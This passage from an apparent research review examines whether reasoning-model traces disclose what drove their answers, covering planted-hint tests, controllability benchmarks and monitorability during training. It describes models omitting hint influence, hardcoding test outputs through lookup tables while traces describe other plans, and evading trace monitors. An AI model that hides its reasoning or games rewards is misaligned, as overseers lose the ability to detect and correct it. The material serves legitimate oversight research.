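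The task can affect whether the reasoning is valid, partly through how easily a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which is the $b$ in Wen and colleagues' proof. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two kinds of task. On MATH-500, models very rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning. They did this far more often when they had to say which of two responses was better, where guessing would be right half the time. The rate on that task ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

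Difficulty also affects how often correct answers come with invalid reasoning, even in mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that in ProcessBench, a 2024 test, up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid traces. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and found that 18.2% of the steps leading to correct answers were wrong, and that half of the steps leading to wrong answers were right.

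Good and bad effects can also occur in the same training run. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sorted training questions by how often the model solved them at the start. On questions it seldom solved, its correct answers tended to rest on poor reasoning. On questions the model struggled to learn, its reasoning stayed poor during training. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning, so the usual doubts about automatic judges apply to these results.

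Those doubts don't arise in chess, because a program can check every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied very small models, of 20 and 50 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to solve chess puzzles. Their reasoning traces improved overall. The models proposed better moves, predicted the opponent's replies more accurately and more often settled on the best move they had considered. On the harder puzzles, training led to correct moves that had been absent before, but also made some wrong moves more likely.

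## Whether the reasoning discloses what drove the answer

A model's answer can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the main influence on the answer. Measuring that dependence can't reveal the omission, so researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### The planted-hint test

Suppose a model correctly answers the face-mask problem with 12, but answers 18 in a second run where the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 18. The hint almost certainly caused the change. The second trace discloses the hint if it cites the professor, but not if it offers only invented arithmetic, such as 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

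Researchers repeat this with many questions and keep only the cases where the hint worked, meaning that the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one. Then

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the hint worked and the trace acknowledges it}}{\text{cases where the hint worked}}.$$

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) reports an early version of this test. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't made to save space. Outcome-based training raised the disclosure rate modestly at first, but the gains soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the exploit in less than 2% of their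 traces.

These rates don't show that a model could hide a complicated plan equally well. Copying a hint takes almost no reasoning, so Korbak and colleagues' argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks doesn't apply.

### Newer open-weight models

Young gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions, with every hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hints were a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, metadata containing an answer key, a note on what the automatic grader expected, an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission, and a reordering of the options that put the wrong answer first. Excluding the reordering, which adds no text for the reasoning to cite, the hints worked 10,276 times.

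Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces relied on the hint. Young's second method counted any trace with a telling keyword, such as "professor", as disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Disclosure, keywords and panel | Disclosure, Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
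| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The methods differ most on the professor's opinion, where the disclosure rate was 97.3% according to keywords and the panel but 53.9% according to Sonnet 4. Many traces evidently mention the professor without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer. That might suffice for monitoring, since a mention is enough to prompt a closer look, but the trace is still misleading about what determined the answer.

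DeepSeek-R1's score is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. So scores from different studies can't show whether newer models disclose more. Comparisons within his study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B higher than the older QwQ-32B, but these are only two pairs, and the companies changed much more than the reward between releases. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

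Some apparent omissions may be cases where the answer changed by accident and there was no influence to disclose. Reordering the options moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%), and some of those answers might have changed after any small edit to the prompt. If every other hint also had 186 accidental matches, removing them would raise disclosure of the "you chose this before" hint from 35.5% to about 50%, because that hint worked only 650 times. Disclosure of the unauthorised answer, which worked 3,232 times, would rise only from 79.4% to 84%. How seldom the first hint worked may therefore explain much of its low score.

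The visible answer discloses much less than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that when models followed a hint, keywords related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, acknowledging hints in 93% of its traces and none of its answers, by keyword count. Someone who read only its answers would conclude that it never acknowledges hints. Outsiders often can't read the traces of commercial models, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) excludes closed models for that reason.

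### OpenAI's wider test

Hints are only one kind of influence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt or environment, as a planted hint does, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solution routes, such as a proof that requires one of several theorems, and ask whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
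- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

The score for each is the product of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers call this score g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that ignored the trace and flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.25, the most that guessing can achieve, so 0.25 is the baseline for the small numbers below.

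OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable by this standard, and that reading traces worked much better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting. Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user, was an exception, with very low scores. Models became more monitorable when they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI also measured monitorability throughout two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. This is the best public evidence that outcome-based training at commercial scale doesn't ruin disclosure. OpenAI cautions that it has data from only two runs and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability. Outsiders can't check the result because the runs are private.

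In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computing and slightly lowers capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model in the middle of the range was far from the trend.

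Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the model's new trace as well as its new answer. This fits the results of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, in which experimenters planted text inside a model's own trace. The planted text reliably changed the answer, but models seldom cited it when asked afterwards. When the planted reasoning was blatantly misaligned, Qwen3-235B cited it only 17.9% of the time.

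### Early gains in small models

The early rise also appears in smaller models, where researchers can vary the training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, rewarding only answer correctness and format. They varied the mix of training problems and used mostly hint-based tests, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the monitor. The table gives changes in g-mean², averaged over both models.

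| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because it compares the starting model with the *best* score in the first 300 steps. The best of several noisy measurements will usually beat a single starting measurement even if nothing has changed. The 0.06 for science could be mostly noise, and training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it clearly less monitorable on coding questions and on tests for sandbagging. The differences between rows are harder to attribute to this bias, since every row uses the same calculation.

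Instruction-following problems ask for things a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Training on them for 600 steps, after 600 steps on the other subjects, produced the highest peaks in monitorability, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. Without that stage, the same mixed training peaked at 0.54 and 0.42. Longer training could explain part of the improvement, but late gains elsewhere in the study were mostly too small to explain all of it. Greater ability didn't explain it, since scores on capability tests had no consistent relationship with monitorability, and among models trained without instruction-following data, the better instruction followers were no more monitorable.

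In further runs on mathematics, the smaller model scored higher when trained on easier problems. It averaged a g-mean² of 0.39 after training on problems it already solved at least half the time, compared with 0.21 after training on problems it usually failed. Scores were also lower on harder test questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't work out the answer relies on the hint without explaining how.

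Xiong and colleagues found that raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. This need not contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, not how much room a model had during training. Extra room during training may encourage rambling, and a finished model that thinks for longer may still have more to disclose. The training result also weakens the argument that any pressure for brevity must harm disclosure, although a cap on length is a blunter pressure than a penalty on every token.

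It is less certain why disclosure rises. Xiong and colleagues found that more monitorable checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) tended to have less varied responses and to pay more attention to the prompt, as measured by the weights the network gives to earlier tokens. They propose that training narrows the model's reasoning to a few consistent patterns that are easier to monitor. But these findings are correlations across checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be correlated.

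The link with attention also suggests that a model may seem more monitorable just because it has learned to go through the prompt item by item. A planted hint is text in the prompt, so such a model will mention it more often, whether or not its reasoning has become more candid in general. Attention from the answer to the trace went down as monitorability went up. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". To check for it, they replaced the conclusion at the end of a trace and looked at whether the answer changed to match. In Qwen3-4B, the more monitorable checkpoints mostly followed their altered traces. In the smaller model, the relationship between monitorability and following the altered trace varied by task.

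### Habits with no hint in the prompt

A model can mention a planted hint in its reasoning, but a habit learned from a faulty reward may leave it nothing in the prompt to point to. Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied such habits in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by training pairs of models on identical prompts. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing what the prompt asked and the other for something else. Neither reward depended on the trace.

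The experiments used three tasks, each with a faulty reward. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, and the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In the second, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally, and it was rewarded for preferring the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, a coding task, the model was rewarded for programs that passed some tests but not all. A monitor then read the reasoning trace, without the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the task as stated.

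Two GPT-OSS models and one Nvidia model learned the faulty goals well. They exceeded the word limit every time, favoured Gemini at least 93% of the time and wrote the partly broken programs about 60% of the time. The monitor flagged only 18% of these runs. Some outputs were three times the word limit even though most of the trace was about staying within it. In some coding runs, the trace shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor did only slightly better overall, and no better on the Gemini task, because the traces there rarely mentioned the source of the responses.

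Control models sometimes write partly broken programs by accident, so Yan and Hewitt adjust the true positive rate. Let $h_1$ be the rate of the rewarded misbehaviour in the model with the faulty reward and $h_0$ the rate in its control. Only a fraction

$$R=\frac{h_1-h_0}{h_1}$$

of the misbehaviour is attributable to the reward, and the true positive rate is divided by $R$, up to a maximum of 1. For the smaller GPT-OSS model on coding, $h_1$ is 0.67 and $h_0$ is 0.15, so $R$ is about 0.78 and flagging 78% of the bad programs earns full marks. Even with this allowance, the average g-mean² was 0.13, about half of what random flagging could earn.

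The title's word "degrades" is a little strong. The original models seldom misbehaved in these ways, so there was no high disclosure rate that could fall, and the scores stayed low as the misbehaviour spread. Exploiting the tasks also took little reasoning. The result is still troubling for anyone who relies on traces to find faulty rewards, because it occurred even though training neither scored the trace nor penalised candour. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward, didn't help on average, and the g-mean² for that task went from 0.21 to 0.19.

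Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy. A separate language model reads sample outputs from a first training run, along with their rewards, and guesses what the reward favours. In a second run, the model being trained sees this guess in the prompt for half of its attempts, and is then trained to produce the successful attempts without it. With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of misbehaving runs, up from 18%. Some false alarm rates also rose, especially on the Gemini task, where the monitor flagged control models that had correctly learned to score the responses equally.

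### Why disclosure can rise, stall or fall

Rewarding only final answers has made models disclose what drove their answers more often in some experiments, made little difference in others, and taught models habits that their reasoning almost never mentions. The $q-v$ formula from the policy gradient is consistent with all of these outcomes. It predicts that training will favour a sentence that discloses an influence on the answer if writing that sentence raises the chance of reward.

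A model might be rewarded for answers that match a usually reliable hint. If it tends to lose track of the hint while it works, writing "the professor thinks 18" keeps the number in the recent text, and training should make such sentences more common. Once the model can copy the hint straight from the prompt, the sentence doesn't affect the reward, so its frequency depends on noise, the KL penalty and habits learned in other training.

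Disclosure can also lower a model's expected reward, even when no scorer reads it. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 95% of the time when it hardcodes the expected outputs without saying so. If it first writes that hardcoding breaks the instructions, it switches to an honest repair half the time, and those repairs pass 35% of the time. Its chance of reward is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 65%, which is 30 percentage points lower, so training will tend to remove the admission. OpenAI mentions that this kind of pressure could be one way reinforcement learning harms monitorability.

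Another obstacle is that training can't reinforce statements a model never writes. Yan and Hewitt gave untrained models reasoning traces written by their coding models and had the untrained models finish the task. Traces from the models trained to describe the reward, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution", led to the rewarded misbehaviour 28 percentage points more often than traces from ordinary training. Such a line would probably have earned extra reward early in training, yet ordinary training didn't produce it, probably because a model asked for working code almost never writes that it should produce buggy code.

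The studies measured the changes in disclosure, but this explanation of them is conjecture because none of the studies measured $q-v$ for a disclosure during training. A direct test would stop a model partway through its trace, make copies of the partial trace, add an acknowledgement to half of them, let the model finish them all and compare the rewards. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether disclosure raised the reward, lowered it or had no effect when disclosure became more or less frequent.

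### Changing the update but not the reward

If disclosure stops improving because information can pass from the prompt to the answer without going through the written reasoning, making that route harder to learn should help. Jia, Benton and Easley tried this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026). They kept ordinary GRPO's automatic check, sampled attempts and advantage calculation, and changed only how each update altered the network.

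They ask three things of a trace: that it be enough to determine the answer, that it contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and that the model actually use it. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, the middle requirement, which they call completeness, is

$$I(x;y\mid z)\approx 0,$$

meaning that someone who has read the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt. This is weaker than disclosure. The quantity can never exceed $H(y\mid z)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. If the trace ends with "so the answer is 18", that uncertainty is close to zero, and the trace counts as complete even if it never mentions the professor. The experiments' direct counts of disclosure are therefore better evidence than these general scores.

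Jia and colleagues tested four changes to the weight update. The most successful, CoT Gradient, updates the weights using only the network's processing of the reasoning tokens. Rewarding a correct answer can still change how the model processes its reasoning, but it can't directly change how the model processes the prompt or the answer.

In the clearest test, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix a faulty program and could see the tests that set their reward. All the versions learned to pass nearly every visible test, partly by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs, but the 4-billion-parameter models passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the lookup table. One trace described a plan to compare parts of two grids and add error handling, but the answer was a table of hardcoded cases. After training with CoT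 Gradient, the traces usually included the table. A language model acting as judge confirmed the pattern.

The evidence from arithmetic is weaker. Jia and colleagues counted a hint as mentioned if its value appeared in the trace, but three quarters of the hints were correct, so a model that ignored the hint would often write the same number. Their last experiment avoids this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong ones. During ordinary training, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and accuracy on problems without hints was the same.

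It isn't clear why CoT Gradient works. Another of the four changes, Gradient Mask, stops the model from learning through the direct attention links between answer and prompt, so it tests little besides the shortcut explanation. On code repair, it left the lookup tables as hidden as ordinary training did. CoT Gradient made shortcuts easier to see, but the coding models still wrote lookup tables, and the mathematics model followed wrong hints about as often as the one with ordinary training.

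## How well models steer their reasoning, and how much they can do without it

Researchers use planted hints and faulty rewards to test whether a model's trace discloses what drove its answer, since in those cases they already know. To judge how far to trust traces when they don't know, developers also measure two abilities that could make traces less informative. *Controllability* is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form or content of its trace. *No-trace capability* is what it can solve without writing any reasoning.

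### Why developers measure these abilities

Monitoring is hard to test directly because a well-behaved model seldom misbehaves during a test, and researchers can't easily reproduce every incentive a model might have to avoid a monitor. It is much easier to measure how well a model can control its written reasoning and how much it can do without it, and developers can track both abilities across checkpoints.

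Korbak and colleagues argue that a Transformer must write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. As a model's no-trace capability grows, it can do more in its activations, so fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning. Controllability is how well the model can steer the reasoning it does write. If a model can't keep one ordinary word out of its trace when a user asks it to, it probably can't keep a whole plan out either.

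A low controllability score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see what matters. Yan and Hewitt's models left their learned habits out of their traces without being told to, which took no skill at controlling text.

A high score on either measure also doesn't show that a model intends to conceal anything. It indicates only what the model could hide if it had a reason to. In a controllability test, the user openly asks the model to change its written reasoning, so a model that complies is following instructions. A model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning is no more secretive than a person who multiplies 12 by 15 in their head.

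### The CoT-Control test

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a controllability test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning trace, and the score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

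OpenAI and its university collaborators tested 13 reasoning models. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists them, and they include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. (The Decoder gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but OpenAI's own page says that no current frontier model it tested exceeded 15.4%.)

The models followed instructions much better in their visible answers, where The Decoder reports scores of 37.8% to 69.3%. They also seemed to understand the instructions for the trace. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

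Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their traces, though the gains shrank as size increased. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace raised its score by at most four percentage points. An automatic search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

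Controllability also fell during reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. OpenAI followed an openly available model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, through its RLVR training and found that its controllability dropped by more than a factor of ten. This suggests that rewarding answers might make traces harder for a model to manipulate, but the evidence is a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics.

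OpenAI called the low scores good news but said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would last. It described the test as an early warning and promised to publish controllability scores for its future frontier models.

### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported a large increase in controllability. The middle column below shows the scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, as given by Financial Express.

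| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Tokens per slip, if slips occur at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | about 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | about 550 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | about 2,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation to help interpret the scores. Most of the instructions give a model many chances to fail, because it can use a forbidden word or a capital letter at any point. If slips occur independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per token, the chance of finishing a trace of $n$ tokens without one is

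$$C=e^{-\lambda n}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, Astra's score corresponds to an average of 0.5 slips per trace, and GPT-5.5's to 4.1. Astra's score is 36 times as high, but GPT-5.5 slips only about eight times as often.

Under the formula, steady progress could also look like a sudden jump. If the average number of slips halved with each new model, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the scores would be 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Real slips are not independent, since a model may ignore an instruction from the start. Still, any test that requires a whole trace to comply will exaggerate changes in this way.

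Comparisons also need to allow for trace length. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled just 0.3% of its traces, but those traces were 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,500 tokens, so that score can't go in the table with Astra's. Even at equal length, the comparison is imperfect because Astra tends to use fewer tokens than earlier models. Its 1,000-token traces therefore probably come from harder problems. Harder problems lower controllability, so the table may understate Astra's advantage.

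OpenAI staff said that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas it fell in the OLMo run. The system card also reported lower monitorability overall. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on traces was "progressively diminishing". thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests Astra's successor is even better at avoiding trace monitors.

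### Mathematics without a trace

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how well Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon was about 30 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about that long. This was far above the trend of earlier GPT models.

The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen these problems, or very similar ones, in training, which could have inflated the estimate. Such contamination is a particular danger in a no-trace test because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out. The institute also had limited time for its tests and did not complete its evaluation of Astra's monitorability in longer tasks with tools. Outsiders can't easily check the result because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched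 off.

Even if the estimate is right, a horizon measured on mathematics is only a rough guide to how much Astra can plan silently. A person who takes half an hour to solve a mathematics problem may spend much of that time on algebra that a network can do quickly. Planning a long series of actions in an unfamiliar computer system makes different demands, so Astra may not be able to silently make a plan that would take a person half an hour.

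### What the November study examined

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). According to Inc. Russia, it followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affect controllability and no-trace capability.

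Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing out their steps, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each actual token $w_i$ in a text of $N$ tokens the probability $p(w_i\mid w_{<i})$, then

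$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i}).$$

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, and that a later model, which scored about 0.76, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics.

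Learning to predict text better plausibly improves a model's silent reasoning, because people often state results without showing how they got them. Suppose a text describes Tyrion's habits and then says that he used 12 masks in two days. To give "12" a high probability, a model must work out the number without a written calculation. Pretraining rewards such predictions wherever a text omits the calculation.

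draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-trace capability of the models that developers later train from it. A correlation across models can't isolate perplexity, because newer models also differ in size, data and later training. But it agrees with OpenAI's study, and the mechanism is credible.

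Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies, but they conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The part of this conclusion based on what models can do without a trace seems more secure, because developers have strong reasons to keep improving pretraining. The link between controllability and monitoring is less certain. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitors.

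### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth has received more attention than the other architectural changes. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column published soon after Astra's release, says that Astra reportedly uses this design.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times. Each token then passes through 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 layers. The 40 extra layer passes let the model do more computation before it writes anything, and they leave no text for a monitor to read. They appeal to developers partly because they add no weights.

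Written reasoning still allows far longer calculations. With $L$ layers and a trace of $T$ tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps is about

$$(T+1)\,L,$$

because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack. Without a trace, the limit is $L$. Doubling the number of layers raises that limit to $2L$, as much as writing a single token would. A trace of 1,000 tokens multiplies it by 1,001.

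This count understates what looping can do. A written token passes on less than 18 bits of information if the model chooses from a vocabulary of 200,000, while a loop passes on thousands of numbers. Many problems may also need only a few more steps than an ordinary model has. But the count shows that modest looping is very different from replacing the trace.

Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This reassured several safety researchers whom the first reports had alarmed, though they still worry that OpenAI or its competitors will increase the number of loops. With enough loops, a model might no longer need to write out its reasoning, even for hard tasks.

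### Explaining Astra's results

Commentators and OpenAI staff have proposed four main explanations for Astra's results. The table shows what each one would directly affect and how researchers could test it.

| Explanation | Direct effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Both measures rise | See whether Astra fits the relationship between perplexity and each measure in earlier models |
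| Training environments | Controllability rises | Train copies of one base model in different environments and measure every checkpoint |
| Limited recurrent depth | No-trace capability rises | Train matched models with and without loops |
| Undetected grading of traces | Controllability rises | Search the training records for scorers that received traces, then repeat the training without them |

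Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the traces. The timing of OpenAI's pretraining progress fits this account of what models can do without a written trace. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from OpenAI's perplexity chart that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and had improved enormously by GPT-6.2. The shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI used little held-out text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

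General capability is a weaker explanation for controllability. GPT-5.4 was more capable than GPT-5.2, but at 10,000 characters it scored 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Under the slip formula, a small change in score can reflect a large change in skill, but here the average number of slips would have fallen only from 6.2 to 5.8. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, at the shorter length, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.5. Something besides a gradual rise in ability seems to have changed, although the trend among earlier models is too short to establish this.

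The training environments are a better candidate. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki points out that models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they score from the text they don't. A model might learn to follow instructions about a message it writes halfway through a task, then apply the same skill to its reasoning trace.

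*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this kind of pressure can affect a trace that no scorer reads. In its experiments, training on outputs alone led models to write traces that hid their bad behaviour. The paper identifies two causes. Models carry habits over from their outputs to their traces, and a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the trace along with the output. These experiments concern concealment, and they don't show that the same training improves compliance with instructions such as avoiding a word. But they weaken any argument that, because OpenAI didn't score Astra's traces, training can't have shaped them.

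Recurrent depth probably accounts for some of the rise in what models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes have this effect, which is compatible with Korbak's statement if the change in Astra was small. But recurrent depth does not by itself teach a model to follow instructions about its written reasoning.

It could still have an indirect effect. A model that can solve a problem in its activations can write anything in its trace, including text that satisfies an arbitrary instruction. Better pretraining would have the same effect. Researchers could check this by sorting the CoT-Control tasks by whether Astra can solve them without a trace. If its new control appears mostly on tasks it can solve without one, no-trace capability may explain most of the rise in controllability. If the control also appears on tasks where Astra needs its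 trace, the training environments or undetected grading become more likely explanations, and the result is more worrying for monitoring.

Undetected grading of traces would easily explain the rise in controllability, since training would then directly reward a model for adjusting its trace. OpenAI says it did not grade Astra's traces, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered after training that scorers had accidentally been given some models' traces. Claude models also had more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did before Astra, and accidental grading is one suggested reason. None of this is evidence that it happened to Astra. Only OpenAI has the records that could rule it out, and it would have to check both Astra's own training and the data from earlier models that Astra learned from.

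A combination of these explanations is most likely, based on the public evidence. Better pretraining probably contributed most to the rise in no-trace capability, with a smaller contribution from looping, and contamination may have inflated the measured gains. The rise in controllability more likely came from reinforcement learning and model-generated data, because OpenAI identified those influences in its study. When OpenAI released Astra, it was still investigating why controllability had increased and whether future training could reverse the increase.

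### Can the March and November findings both hold?

The March finding was that RLVR greatly reduced controllability, and the November finding was that reinforcement learning can increase it. These findings conflict only if reinforcement learning must have the same effect in every environment, and nothing about the policy gradient implies that it must.

In the OLMo run, the model trained on mathematics problems and was rewarded for right answers. Following an instruction about how to word its trace would not have earned any reward, and its way of writing could become so fixed that a user's request no longer changed it. A commercial model also trains on tasks where it must keep to a format, write to other agents or obey a rule throughout a long piece of work. Following instructions on those tasks makes reward more likely, and the habit can spread to the trace.

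Trace length may also explain part of the difference. Answer-only training often makes traces longer, which gives the model more chances to break an instruction. If a model slips once per 500 tokens on average, 37% of its 500-token traces would comply, but only 2% of its 2,000-token traces would, with no change in its skill. If OLMo's traces grew during training, this could account for some of its apparent loss of control. The figures for Astra compare traces of similar length, so this problem affects them less.

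Both findings can therefore be true, but neither supports a general rule about reinforcement learning. To find out which differences matter, researchers could train copies of the OLMo base model on mathematics alone, on instruction following alone and on tasks with supervised messages, then compare their controllability at equal trace lengths. They should measure disclosure in the same runs, because Xiong and colleagues found that training small models on instruction following made them more likely to reveal planted hints. If the same training also gives models more control over their traces, it could improve monitoring in ordinary use while making the models more able to defeat a monitor.

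## What happens when the reward does look at the reasoning

If unscored traces can become hard to read or leave out what matters, developers could try scoring them. In *direct grading*, the scorer that sets the reward reads the trace as well as the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid direct grading, but both have done it by accident.

### Why developers leave traces unscored

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for incriminating thoughts can teach it to hide its intent while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning traces. Developers who want to show users presentable reasoning can have a separate model summarise the trace.

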